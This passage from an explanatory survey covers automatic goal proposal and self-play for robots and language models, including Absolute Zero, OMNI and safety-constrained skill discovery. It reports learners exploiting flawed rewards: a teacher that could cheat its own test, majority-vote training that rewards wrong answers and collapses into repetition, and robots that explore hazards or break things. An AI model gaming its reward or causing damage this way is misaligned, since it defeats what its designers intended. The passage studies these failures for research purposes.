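Whenever Alice sets a goal, she also produces a solution to it, namely her own sequence of actions. If Bob fails, the program labels every step of that sequence with the final arrangement as the goal and trains Bob to imitate it. Hindsight replay uses a similar relabelling to learn from the solver's own attempts. Plappert and colleagues call their version *Alice behavioral cloning*, and Bob's loss becomes

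loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 0.5 × imitation loss.

The imitation loss is

− average of clip(π_new(a | s, g) ÷ π_old(a | s, g), 0.8, 1.2),

where *a* is the action that Alice took in state *s* on the way to goal *g*. The fraction compares Bob's probability of taking that action after the update with his probability before it. The "clip" function replaces anything below 0.8 with 0.8 and anything above 1.2 with 1.2. Once an action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that update, so one batch of demonstrations can't change Bob's policy too drastically.

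Bob imitates Alice only when he fails to reach her goal, because her route can be poor. She may have pushed a block around for most of her turn and arrived at the final arrangement by accident. If Bob has found his own solution, imitating hers could make him worse.

### Blocks, dominoes and chess pieces

The first tests used one or two blocks. Bob learned to push blocks to given positions, flip them, lift one into the air and stack two in the right order, although the researchers had put none of these tasks into the training.

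Plappert and colleagues compared him with policies trained directly on the test tasks:

- with no curriculum, the policy learned nothing;
- when the distance to the goal grew gradually, it learned only to push and flip a single block;
- when the share of lifting and stacking goals grew gradually, it learned nothing;
- with both curricula combined, it still could not lift or stack.

The researchers say that they spent a decent amount of time improving these curricula and found it especially hard to compete with self-play.

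Imitation was essential to that result. When the researchers removed it and left the rest of the game unchanged, Bob failed every test task. The hand-written curricula had no Alice to supply demonstrations, so the fact that self-play with imitation beat them doesn't show that Alice chose better goals than the researchers did.

Other changes did less damage. Without the limit on imitation updates, Bob learned to lift and stack slightly more slowly and with some instability. When he imitated Alice after successes as well as failures, learning to flip blocks became noticeably unstable. With one goal per episode instead of five, learning was much slower and less stable.

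Alice also set goals that nobody had thought to test. She lifted several blocks at once, and she built a tower and kept it balanced with a joint of the arm. Bob eventually learned to do both with help from her demonstrations. In two-block matches between players from different stages of training, later Alices were harder for the same Bob to beat, and later Bobs solved more of the same Alice's goals.

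The larger experiment used up to ten objects of many shapes and also gave the policies camera images. Each policy trained on 256 graphics processors, compared with one in the block experiments. The tests used only objects that had not appeared in training, and included setting a table, placing chess pieces beside a board, standing dominoes in a curve, assembling a wooden rainbow and solving a tangram, a puzzle of seven flat pieces.

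Bob did reasonably well on many of the tasks, each tested over 100 trials. It had difficulty trapping balls between cylinders, which requires careful handling of rolling objects, and building the rainbow, whose pieces are concave. It had partly learned to stack blocks in the right order, but this did not generalize to towers of arbitrary height.

All of these experiments took place in simulation. Bob has to start from exactly the same state as Alice, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard on a real table. Plappert and colleagues proposed to train both players in simulation and then adapt Bob to a physical robot.

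### From simulation to a real arm

In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) carried out a version of that plan with a single 5-centimetre cube. Bob's policy consisted of four basic skills and a network that blended them. After self-play in simulation, the team froze the skills and trained a new blending network for each of six changed tasks, using three random seeds per task.

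With a wall across the table, the new network succeeded 98% of the time, while the original Bob, with no training after self-play, never succeeded. When the cube had to go into a box, the new network succeeded 98% of the time and the original Bob 27%. The new networks had an advantage in these comparisons because they had practised the changed tasks and the original Bob had not. When the only change was a larger area, the original Bob did better, with 94% against 83%. The skills transferred poorly to pushing with a closed gripper, because self-play had favoured grasping. The new network succeeded 52% of the time there, while training from scratch with hindsight replay reached 85% to 92%.

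The team then ran two of the simulated policies on a real arm without further training. The arm succeeded in 83% of 103 trials on the larger area and in 59% of 36 trials with a wall, which was cardboard so that collisions would not damage the robot. The policies also tended to push the gripper into the table, so Jansonnie and colleagues stopped it from going that low, which they describe as strictly necessary for running the policies safely. They attribute the collisions with the wall to a reward that encourages success but does not account for safety.

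### Solvable traffic accidents

In traffic, a driver's success depends on what others do, so reaching a goal first is no longer enough. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, adapted the game for simulated cars. The teacher (Alice) drives some of the cars and tries to make the student (Bob), who drives the others, crash. The teacher then has to show that a better driver could have avoided the crash by driving the student's cars through the same scene. Its reward is

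student's collisions − teacher's collisions when driving every car + realism,

where realism measures how closely both versions of the scene resemble recorded traffic.

The teacher could cheat by driving its own cars more gently when it takes the student's place. To prevent this, the program records how the teacher's cars move in one version of the scene and replays those movements in the other. It also splits the teacher into two policies, one that creates a difficult situation and one that demonstrates how to get out of it.

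The paper reworks the equilibrium argument for this game, again assuming policies that can represent any behaviour. In a sufficiently realistic scene that has a safe solution, a student at equilibrium crashes only if every safe manoeuvre is much less realistic than the crash. This can happen because the student's reward also includes realism, so a crash that looks like normal driving can earn more reward than a safe swerve that doesn't.

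On more than 100 hand-designed dangerous highway scenes, the student had a collision rate of 8.2%, compared with 12.7% for the next best method, which searches for dangerous scenes without a learning teacher. Zhang and colleagues also tested the teacher's reward by removing the requirement that the teacher solve its own scenes. The student's collision rate in dangerous scenes then fell from 8.8% to 2.1%, but its rate in ordinary highway traffic rose from zero to 1.8%. Training on nearly impossible scenes had made the student too cautious, and it took extreme evasive action unnecessarily. All the tests were in simulation.

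### Alices that read code

Language models now play similar games with written problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces this line of work to the 2017 paper, while *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces it to OpenAI's work with a robot arm. In robotics, language models have also changed the rules of the game so that Alice no longer has to reach the goal.

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called RALLY. Bob is a language model that writes a control program for a robot and revises it after failures. Alice is another language model that reads the program and the records of its runs, looks for a weakness, and builds a simulated scene to expose it. For example, if the program locates objects only at the start of a run, Alice can move one halfway through. Neither model's weights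 change, and the finished program runs on the robot without further revision.

Since Alice doesn't demonstrate a solution, a scene might be impossible. RALLY deals with this through Alice's score, which for a scene of this kind is

(1 − s₀) × max(0, s_end − s₀),

where s₀ is the program's success rate on the scene before Bob revises it, and s_end is the rate two rounds later. A scene that Bob goes from never solving to solving 80% of the time scores 0.8. One that he never learns to solve scores 0, as does one that he could always solve. Alice sees her earlier scores when she chooses the next scene, and if two scenes with the same type of change earn almost nothing, the system bars her from using that type again. OpenAI's Alice, by contrast, earned 5 points for a failure whether or not Bob ever learned from it.

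This training raised the success of four versions of Bob on unfamiliar variations of simulated table-top tasks by 14 to 20 percentage points. Most of the gain came from Alice's access to the code. In a smaller test, success rose by 2.5 points when Alice saw only the records of the runs and by 14.8 when she also read the code. Keeping only the random scenes that Bob solved about half the time, a rule like Goal GAN's, slightly lowered his success.

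Alice can also help by proposing related tasks that need only small changes to the program. Yoo and colleagues trained a program this way entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 74 of 80 trials (92.5%) across four new tasks, such as putting a strawberry in a box or one cup inside another. Without Alice, Bob failed all 80 trials, but his program had been refined for only one task, putting one particular object in a basket or box. Alice still needs written guidelines on what to propose, and she can build tasks only from what the simulator contains.

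*RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) improves the proposer too. The system uses one set of prompts, tools and notes to choose practice tasks and another to carry them out, and it revises the two sets in turn while the underlying models stay fixed. Before adding a newly built task to the practice set, it checks that the scene is physically valid, that the robot can reach what it needs to, and that the instruction matches the goal. These checks don't guarantee that the whole task can be solved, as Alice did in the original game by reaching the goal herself.

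After this process, RoboACE's success rate on a simulated benchmark of altered table-top tasks rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its robot controller scored 60.5% on the same tasks by itself, so most of the gain was new ability. On the unaltered version of the benchmark, RoboACE's success rate rose from 63.5% to 99.0%. The controller alone already scored 96.9% there, so the revisions mostly stopped the surrounding software from interfering with the controller. All these figures come from a single development run.

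## Steering and limiting which goals are proposed

A proposer that looks only for difficulty or novelty can choose useless goals, because a task can be hard in countless ways and people care about few of them. Racanière and colleagues give the example of teaching a self-driving car to do flips, which would be difficult and new but useless. They argue that asymmetric self-play has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the tasks people want resemble repeating or undoing another player's actions. Their remedy is to train the proposer partly on examples of the goals people want.

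### A setter, a solver and a judge

Their system has three main neural networks. The *solver* is a goal-conditioned policy with a sparse reward. The *judge* learns from the solver's results to predict its chance of reaching any given goal. The *setter* proposes goals by turning random numbers *z* and a requested success rate *f* into a goal, S(z, f). The program draws *f* uniformly between 0 and 1, so the solver practises on easy, middling and hard goals, whereas Goal GAN targets only goals of intermediate difficulty.

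A goal is *valid* if some policy could reach it, however skilled that policy would have to be. Its *feasibility* is the current solver's chance of reaching it. The setter learns to minimise the sum of three losses:

- The **validity loss** is low when the setter is likely to produce goals that the solver has already reached, whether or not it was trying to reach them.
- The **feasibility loss** is the average of (J(S(z, f)) − log(f ÷ (1 − f)))², where J is the judge's estimate expressed as log odds. It is low when goals are as hard as requested.
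- The **coverage loss** is the average of log p(S(z, f)), where p is the probability density with which the setter produces a goal. It is low when the goals are spread widely.

Suppose the program requests a success rate of 75%, which is 1.10 in log odds. If the judge predicts a 50% success rate for the setter's goal, or 0 in log odds, the feasibility loss is 1.10² = 1.21. If it predicts 25%, the loss is 4.83. In tests early in training, the solver succeeded slightly more often than requested, probably because the judge's estimates lagged behind the solver's improvement.

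When people can supply examples of the goals they want, a fourth loss measures *desirability*. An extra network, D, learns to give low scores to the wanted goals and high scores to the setter's goals. The setter's added loss is

β × average of D(S(z, f)),

where β is a weight that people choose. The setter lowers this loss by producing goals that resemble the wanted ones. Early on, its goals have to be easy and may look nothing like the wanted ones, so Racanière and colleagues chose a type of network whose scores still indicate a useful direction when the two sets don't overlap.

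### Finding colours and combining objects

The first test used the colour-finding task from the comparison with Goal GAN, along with a harder version in which the agent had to bring two colours side by side into view. The agent could move objects, and some goals required several steps. For example, if there was no green in the room, the agent could carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them.

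The second test was an "alchemy" game on a 9 by 9 grid with four objects, whose colours changed every episode. The agent picked up an object by walking onto it and could not put it down. If it picked up a second object, the two merged into a new one. The goal was to make a particular object.

The cost of removing a loss depended on the task:

- For single colours, several smaller sets of losses were enough.
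- For pairs of colours, removing any of the three made the solver substantially worse.
- In alchemy, the solver needed the validity and coverage losses. Removing the feasibility loss only made the results less consistent.

With the coverage loss alone, the setter's goals were extremely varied, but most of them were impossible. These comparisons used three runs per condition.

Steering was most useful for pairs of colours. The wanted goals were pairs drawn from 12 bright colours, which random behaviour rarely produces. The solver learned nothing by practising only those pairs. It eventually learned them with an unsteered setter, but steering helped it learn them much sooner without hurting its performance on randomly chosen colour pairs.

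In alchemy, the wanted goals were the hardest ones, which required combining half of the objects. Practising only these goals led to faster learning at first, because the solver could sometimes reach them from the start, while the setter still had to learn which objects were possible in each new grid. The steered system later overtook this approach and mastered the task sooner. But with more objects and colours, the setter could not learn to produce feasible goals reliably, so steering depends on a setter that has already learned what is possible.

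The desirability loss adds the designers' purpose to the setter's objective, much as AMIGo does by sharing the task reward with its teacher. It makes wanted goals more common but doesn't forbid others. The setter still lowers its loss by covering the goal space, so it may still propose a harmful goal that the solver can reach.

### Why coverage includes broken things

Skew-Fit aims to spread goals evenly over all valid states, which can include unwanted ones. If a robot practises at a table with a cup on it, most of these goals would be broken cups, because the pieces of a broken cup can lie in far more arrangements than a whole cup can. If the cup breaks by accident, giving more weight to rare states also makes the proposer choose the broken cup as a goal more often.

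Irreversible events also reduce coverage. Once the cup is broken, the solver cannot return to any state in which the cup was whole unless someone replaces it. The objective assigns these states no more value than others, so the solver has no special reason to avoid losing them.

Experiments on *skill discovery*, which is closely related to goal-proposing, found this kind of behaviour. In skill discovery, the solver receives a random code instead of a goal and is rewarded for behaving differently for different codes. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested METRA, a method that favours skills leading to states many steps apart, in a simulated area whose left half was declared hazardous. METRA explored both halves because nothing in its reward distinguished them. *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) found that a simulated two-armed robot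 without safety limits kept pushing a box out of its reach and exceeding the allowed contact force.

The simplest remedy is to leave bad goals out of the goal space. Pong and colleagues confined the goals for their real robot's hand to a small cube. A penalty is a softer limit, and OpenAI's Alice could still gain from proposing a penalised goal if Bob was likely enough to fail it. In both cases people have to foresee which goals are bad. Limiting goals also doesn't control how the solver reaches them, so a robot might knock over a cup on its way to a harmless goal. Several methods therefore limit the solver's actions instead.

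### Learning which states allow no return

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, treat an action as safe if the robot can undo it. They train two policies that take turns. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* tries to bring the world back to its starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action *a* in state *s*, the program checks that

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

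Q_reset estimates the future reward the reset policy will earn if the action goes ahead. In the simplest case, where a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, it estimates the probability that the reset will work. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the program allows more actions and the forward policy can explore further.

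The reset policy sometimes fails, and the environment then needs a *hard reset*, which on a real robot usually means a person has to intervene. All the experiments were in simulation, where no one had to intervene, but the number of hard resets indicates how often a real robot would have needed help.

In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. When a simulated arm had to push a puck without knocking it out of reach, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. A two-legged runner on a cliff earned more reward than under ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many hard resets, because it spent less time stranded after a fall. These figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, and in most experiments every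 run did.

A higher threshold makes the agent safer but restricts its exploration. The program estimates Q_reset with several networks, which may disagree. In the grid world, the agent failed to solve the task when the program blocked actions whose lowest or average estimate was below a high threshold. The agent explored efficiently only when the program blocked an action if every estimate was below the threshold. On the continuous-movement tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

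*Leave no Trace* constrains actions and does not choose goals, but blocking actions can also limit which goals the agent reaches. In one grid world, two goals gave equal reward, but the agent could return from only one of them. The reset policy kept the forward policy away from the other goal.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the reset policy the task of inserting a peg into a hole. The forward policy pulled the peg out until the program estimated that the reset policy might not be able to put it back. As the reset policy improved, the peg moved further from the hole before this happened, which produced a curriculum of harder starting positions. A learner that practised only insertion, with the program removing the peg each time, never solved the task.

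However, the system can't learn to avoid a danger until it has visited that state or a similar one, so the first breakages still happen. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that it treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether a robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach. Reversibility is also only a rough stand-in for safety. Some useful tasks, such as cutting wood, are irreversible, and an action a robot can physically undo may still hurt someone.

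### Learning to stay safe first

One way to avoid those first breakages on a real system is to let them happen in simulation. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy that returns the system to a stable condition, then train a goal-conditioned policy. During the second stage, the program estimates the risk at every step and decides which policy acts. The risk depends on how long the safety policy would need to restore stability in the worst 10% of cases and how close the system might come to failure on the way.

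They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone, both of which fail if their motors do nothing. The goals were positions for the cart or drone. For the cart, a mistake meant running off the track or letting the pole tip more than about 23 degrees. Each run had at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps with the cart and at most 7 in a million with the drone, and some had none. Ordinary goal-conditioned learning with hindsight replay made far more mistakes.

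This safety reduced the cart's success rate to 70% on average, compared with 98% for ordinary learning. The drone reached almost as many goals as with ordinary learning, though results varied more. The switching rule for the cart also mattered a great deal:

| Safety policy takes over when recovery would take | Goal-seeking policy resumes when it would take | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 steps | Less than 30 steps | No mistakes, but very poor coverage |
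| More than 70 steps | Less than 70 steps | Better coverage, but very poor safety |
| More than 70 steps | Less than 30 steps | Best balance of the three |

The method constrains only actions, and the program still samples goals uniformly from the whole allowed range. Some of the cart's goals were so close to the end of the track that the safety policy prevented it from reaching them. A proposer that accounted for the safety policy could exclude those goals, but this system doesn't have one.

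The results also depended on how well the safety policy had learned in simulation. Of four safety policies for the cart, one allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25 in a single run. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that the safety policy was in control every time the cart failed, so the program had detected the danger but switched policies too late.

### Building safety into the skills

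Kim, Kwon and colleagues wanted skills that a robot could reuse for many tasks without new safety training each time. They defined five kinds of unsafe state for their two-armed robot:

- a joint beyond 95% of its physical limit;
- a joint turning faster than 10 radians per second;
- a contact force of 100 newtons or more;
- a hand moving faster than 2 metres per second;
- an object outside the robot's reach.

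A *safety critic*, a network that estimates the future risk of entering such a state, then becomes part of the training objective:

value of the skill − λ × (estimated risk − ε).

Here ε is the risk the designers accept. The program raises λ while the risk is above ε, so unsafe skills become increasingly less worthwhile. The method constrains the solver's behaviour, but the codes the solver receives still come from a fixed random distribution.

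The team then trained a second policy to choose among the skills to move or turn a box. With skills learned without safety limits, almost every episode had a violation. With the safe skills, the robot performed better and learned faster, possibly because there were fewer behaviours to search through. When Kim, Kwon and colleagues strung random skills together for longer than in training, over 90% of episodes were still free of violations. That is a large improvement, but a violation in one episode out of ten would be too many for a real robot. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues point out that the method also doesn't prevent unsafe actions during training, which Kim, Kwon and colleagues ran in 16,000 parallel simulations.

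*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applies a similar constraint to robots that discover skills in the real world, where a fall can damage the robot. It requires the expected safety cost of every skill to stay at or below zero. This method also limits behaviour and relies on people to define what is unsafe.

### Learning from examples of what to avoid

Sometimes it is easier to recognise bad behaviour than to write a rule against it. The method in *Do's and Don'ts*, called DoDont, learns from short videos, usually four of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. A network learns to tell which group a small movement comes from, and its output, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward for discovering skills:

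new reward = estimated chance that the movement is wanted × METRA's reward.

A movement with a score of 0.05 therefore gets only a twentieth of the reward METRA would give it, however novel it is. Kim, Lee and colleagues also tried adding the network's output to the reward instead of multiplying by it, but none of the versions they tried did as well. With addition, a large enough reward for novelty can outweigh a fixed bonus for good behaviour.

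In the test with the hazardous left half, the DoDont agent stayed mostly in the safe half and still explored it well. A handwritten reward of 1 for the safe half and 0 for the hazardous half did better, which is not surprising for such a simple rule. The wanted videos showed movement to the right and the unwanted ones showed movement to the left, so the network may have learned about direction as well as location.

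Videos were more useful for teaching a simulated two-legged runner to run without flipping over. A handwritten reward for running, minus a penalty for flipping, worked poorly because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty. With DoDont, the runner learned to run and avoided flipping. Examples of unwanted behavior were important here too, since a four-legged robot in a similar test learned much more slowly without them. All the videos came from the same simulated environments as the tests, and such footage is hard to get for a real robot.

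*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses human preferences instead of videos. In one test, simulated robots learned to avoid hazardous circles on the floor of a room. A single number sets the weight of the preferences, and when the researchers made it negative, the system could discover skills contrary to human values. They recommend keeping the number positive, but the method doesn't enforce this.

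*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois et al., 2026) describes a system that first explores varied behaviours and uses human guidance only when asked. This may help people pick out relevant skills, but feedback after exploration can't prevent damage during it.

These three methods change which skills are worth learning. They don't propose explicit goals or block individual actions, so an unwanted behaviour can still occur if it is unusual enough.

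### Judging which goals are interesting

Many goals are harmless but not worth much practice. A household robot could make steady progress indefinitely by arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to identify such tasks, on the grounds that the model has learned from human writing what people find interesting or boring. OMNI chooses the solver's goals but not its actions.

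The program first weights each task by the recent change in the solver's success rate. A language model then reads a list of what the solver can already do and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring, and the program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring variations such as collecting two or three pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the solver always failed. If the solver were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the filter and 0.6% with it.

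The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the solver succeeds at least 20% of the time. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks given as written instructions.

| How the program chooses tasks | All tasks learned in Crafter | Interesting tasks learned in Crafter | Success on interesting tasks in Crafter | Tasks learned in BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly at random | 4 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
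| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% | 4 |
| Learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% | 8 |

OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it hardly practised them. It did about as well as a version that replaced the language model with an ideal judge, which was possible only because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. The language model had to recognise fairly obvious repetition, and it also did so when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones.

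In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, OMNI used GPT-4 to generate tasks and write the code that tests for success. One task was to slice a potato with a knife, and its test checked whether the potato was sliced. The solver learned more tasks, such as picking up an egg and breaking it, than it did with randomly generated tasks. Because the language model supplies both the goal and the success test, people control fewer parts of the system than in most earlier designs.

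*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has a language model write the environments as code. In a second check, a language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is still interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* includes this check partly because language models are often better at judging ideas than at producing them.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues did not test whether OMNI avoids harmful tasks. They had removed enemies and the need for food from Crafter, so the game offered little opportunity for harm. A task can also be interesting because it is dangerous, so filtering tasks for interest does not replace a safety limit.

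### A single goal and no proposer

A person who wants one particular result could give the solver that goal every time. *A Single Goal is All You Need* does this with a contrastive learner, which represents a state and action as one list of numbers and a possible future state as another. Training makes the two lists more alike if the future state came later in the same attempt, and less alike if it came from a different one. The policy then picks actions whose list best matches the goal's.

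The solver always attempts the one hard goal, but the program also trains the policy on other states from its record. Removing this extra training made the results worse. The policy is still goal-conditioned, although nothing proposes easier goals for it to attempt.

The four tests were simulated, with five runs each. Random behaviour never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each robot-arm task or 400,000 at the maze. The single-goal learner first succeeded after the following numbers of attempts, on average:

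| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Putting a peg into a hole | 15,895 |
| Getting through a spiral maze | 11,724 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of learner on goals people had chosen, from easy ones up to the hard one. Its final success rates were considerably lower on all four tasks. A method that automatically chooses a point halfway to the goal reached the goal only in the maze. An established algorithm with a handwritten reward for progress rarely succeeded.

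So even a curriculum designed by people can be worse than none. But the experiments did not include Goal GAN, Skew-Fit, AMIGo or asymmetric self-play, so they don't show that a single goal beats a learned proposer in general. The result also depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Exploration was no longer effective when a single network took the state, action and goal together, in place of the two separate lists. A single goal also makes sense only if people know what they want and can describe it as a state, whereas Skew-Fit needs no goal in advance.

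An impossible goal did not work as a general substitute for a proposer. In a maze, the learner seemed to head towards the impossible goal and then got stuck after exploring few places. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* reports that, in a simplified version with a table of representations, an imaginary goal did lead the learner through all four rooms of a small maze.

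A goal chosen by a person also doesn't determine how the arm reaches it. In different runs, the arm learned to flick the block into the other bin or to lift it and drop it gently. Before it succeeded, it punched the box lid, knocked the peg against the box and pushed the block far away. These actions could damage a real robot or its surroundings, so the arm's actions still need limits even when a person chooses a single goal.

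*Demystifying the Mechanisms* suggests one way to add such limits. The researchers changed the representation of every state in one room to the exact opposite of the goal's. The agent then avoided that room during and after training and found other routes to the goal. When they instead made a patch of floor look like the goal to the agent, it often detoured to the patch, even on trips that ended at the real goal. The experiments are preliminary, and the researchers knew in advance which states belonged to the avoided room.

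## Language models that write and solve their own tasks

In the robot and grid-world experiments, a goal was usually a state for the solver to reach. Language models can also act as proposer and solver, with goals written as text. The proposer writes a task, such as a question, a program or a theorem, and the solver attempts it. The success test may be running a program, checking a proof by computer, or taking a vote among the solver's own answers.

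Unlike Alice in the original game, a language model can set a task without having solved it. The theorem may be false, the question may have no answer, or the program may print something different each time it runs. The system therefore needs another way to establish that the task has a right answer.

### Absolute Zero: three kinds of puzzle

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on Python puzzles that the model wrote itself, using different prompts for writing and solving. Each puzzle is built from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees some of these parts and has to supply the missing one.

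| Task type | Proposer writes | Solver sees | Solver supplies | Python checks that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The program and the input | The output | It equals the real output |
| Abduction | A program and an input | The program and the output | An input | The program turns it into the same output |
| Induction | Several inputs for an existing program, and a description | Half of the input-output pairs, and the description | A program | It gives the right outputs, including for the hidden pairs |

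Suppose the proposer writes a program that sorts a list, with 3, 1, 2 as the input. In the deduction task, the solver has to work out that the program returns 1, 2, 3. In the abduction task, the solver sees 1, 2, 3 and may answer with those numbers in any order, since every order sorts to the same list.

A round of training for deduction or abduction goes like this:

1. The model sees a few of its past tasks and a request to write a different one.
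2. Python runs the new program on its input. The system discards the task if the program fails, returns nothing, uses a package from a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the remaining tasks as the solver, and Python checks its answers.
4. Training updates the model on the rewards from both roles.

The proposer doesn't have to solve its own deduction task, because running the program in Python gives the answer. Abduction and induction tasks always have at least one solution, which is the proposer's own input for abduction and the existing program for induction. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

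### The proposer's reward

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

With eight attempts per task, it works out as follows.

| Successes | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

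Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver manages only once. Very hard tasks are a gamble for the proposer, since the solver may fail all eight attempts. If the true chance of success is *p* and the attempts are independent, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

A proposed task earns the highest average reward, about 0.65, when its chance of success is about 26%, whereas Goal GAN's filter favours goals with a success rate near 50%. A task with a 5% chance of success earns 0.29 on average. A proposal that fails Python's checks earns −1.

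Each proposed goal here is a single puzzle, and the proposer's objective is a solve rate that is low but above zero. The designers want a model that reasons better about code and mathematics in general, but that isn't part of the objective.

### Scores, and how much the proposer added

The best-known result comes from the 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5. Its average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on code. Its overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that trains on human-written mathematics.

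These scores were the highest in a class of small models in 2025, but two systems from 2026, described below, have since beaten Absolute Zero from the same starting model. Newer models also start from a higher level. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B averaged about 18% on the 2025 and 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, before self-training. The two main Absolute Zero models scored 10% and 13% on the 2025 problems after self-training.

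Rewarding the proposer accounted for little of the gain. With the full method, Zhao and colleagues raised the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the score still reached 45.4. Removing the induction tasks from the full method lowered the score more, to 43.8.

*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the code model. With Absolute Zero's reward, the model averaged 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics over three runs. In a single run that trained only the solver, it scored 55.0% and 48.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from practising on tasks that Python can check, and only a small part from rewarding the proposer for difficulty.

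### Voting on the answer

Python can't check the answer to an algebra problem written in words, so *Self-Questioning Language Models* tries to do without an outside checker. The proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question. The solver answers it several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Asking the proposer for the answer as well would not help, because it shares the solver's weights and is equally prone to error.

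The solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for each of the others. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if they are all the same or all different. Suppose the right answer is 421, but five attempts out of eight give 412 and one gives 421. The solver earns 1 for each of the five wrong answers and 0 for the right one, and the proposer earns 1.

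For programming tasks, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction of them that its program passes. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. This rule can reward the proposer's mistakes. If one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, so the proposer is rewarded as if the task were of intermediate difficulty.

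The experiments used models with 3 billion parameters and three training runs per task.

| Test | Before training | After self-play | Rewarding only the answer's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Programming contest problems | 32.0% | 39.1% | Not tested |

On linear equations, about 11 of the 16 points gained came from learning to format answers properly, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. The gain in multiplication is more convincing. The vote works there because the model was already right most of the time.

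Majority voting can also appear to be working while the model is failing. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model trained with majority votes as its reward increasingly fell into endless repetition. The share of its test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, while the majority answers in training became more accurate and more unanimous. The questions came from an existing collection, so the proposer did not cause the failure.

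### Filtering tasks or grading answers

A designer can protect such a loop by filtering the tasks or by grading the answers against the truth. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks like Absolute Zero's deduction puzzles. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any readable proposal entered the training set.

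The solver's reward depended on either the real output or how many of its 16 attempts agreed. The proposer's reward was again higher for harder tasks, with difficulty measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues ran everything in both Python and a tiny language with 15 operations, whose programs always return a single whole number. The table gives the final accuracy.

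| Filter | Solver graded against | Difficulty measured against | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Its other attempts | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its other attempts | Proposer's claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Real output | Proposer's claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Its other attempts | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
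| Off | Its other attempts | Proposer's claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

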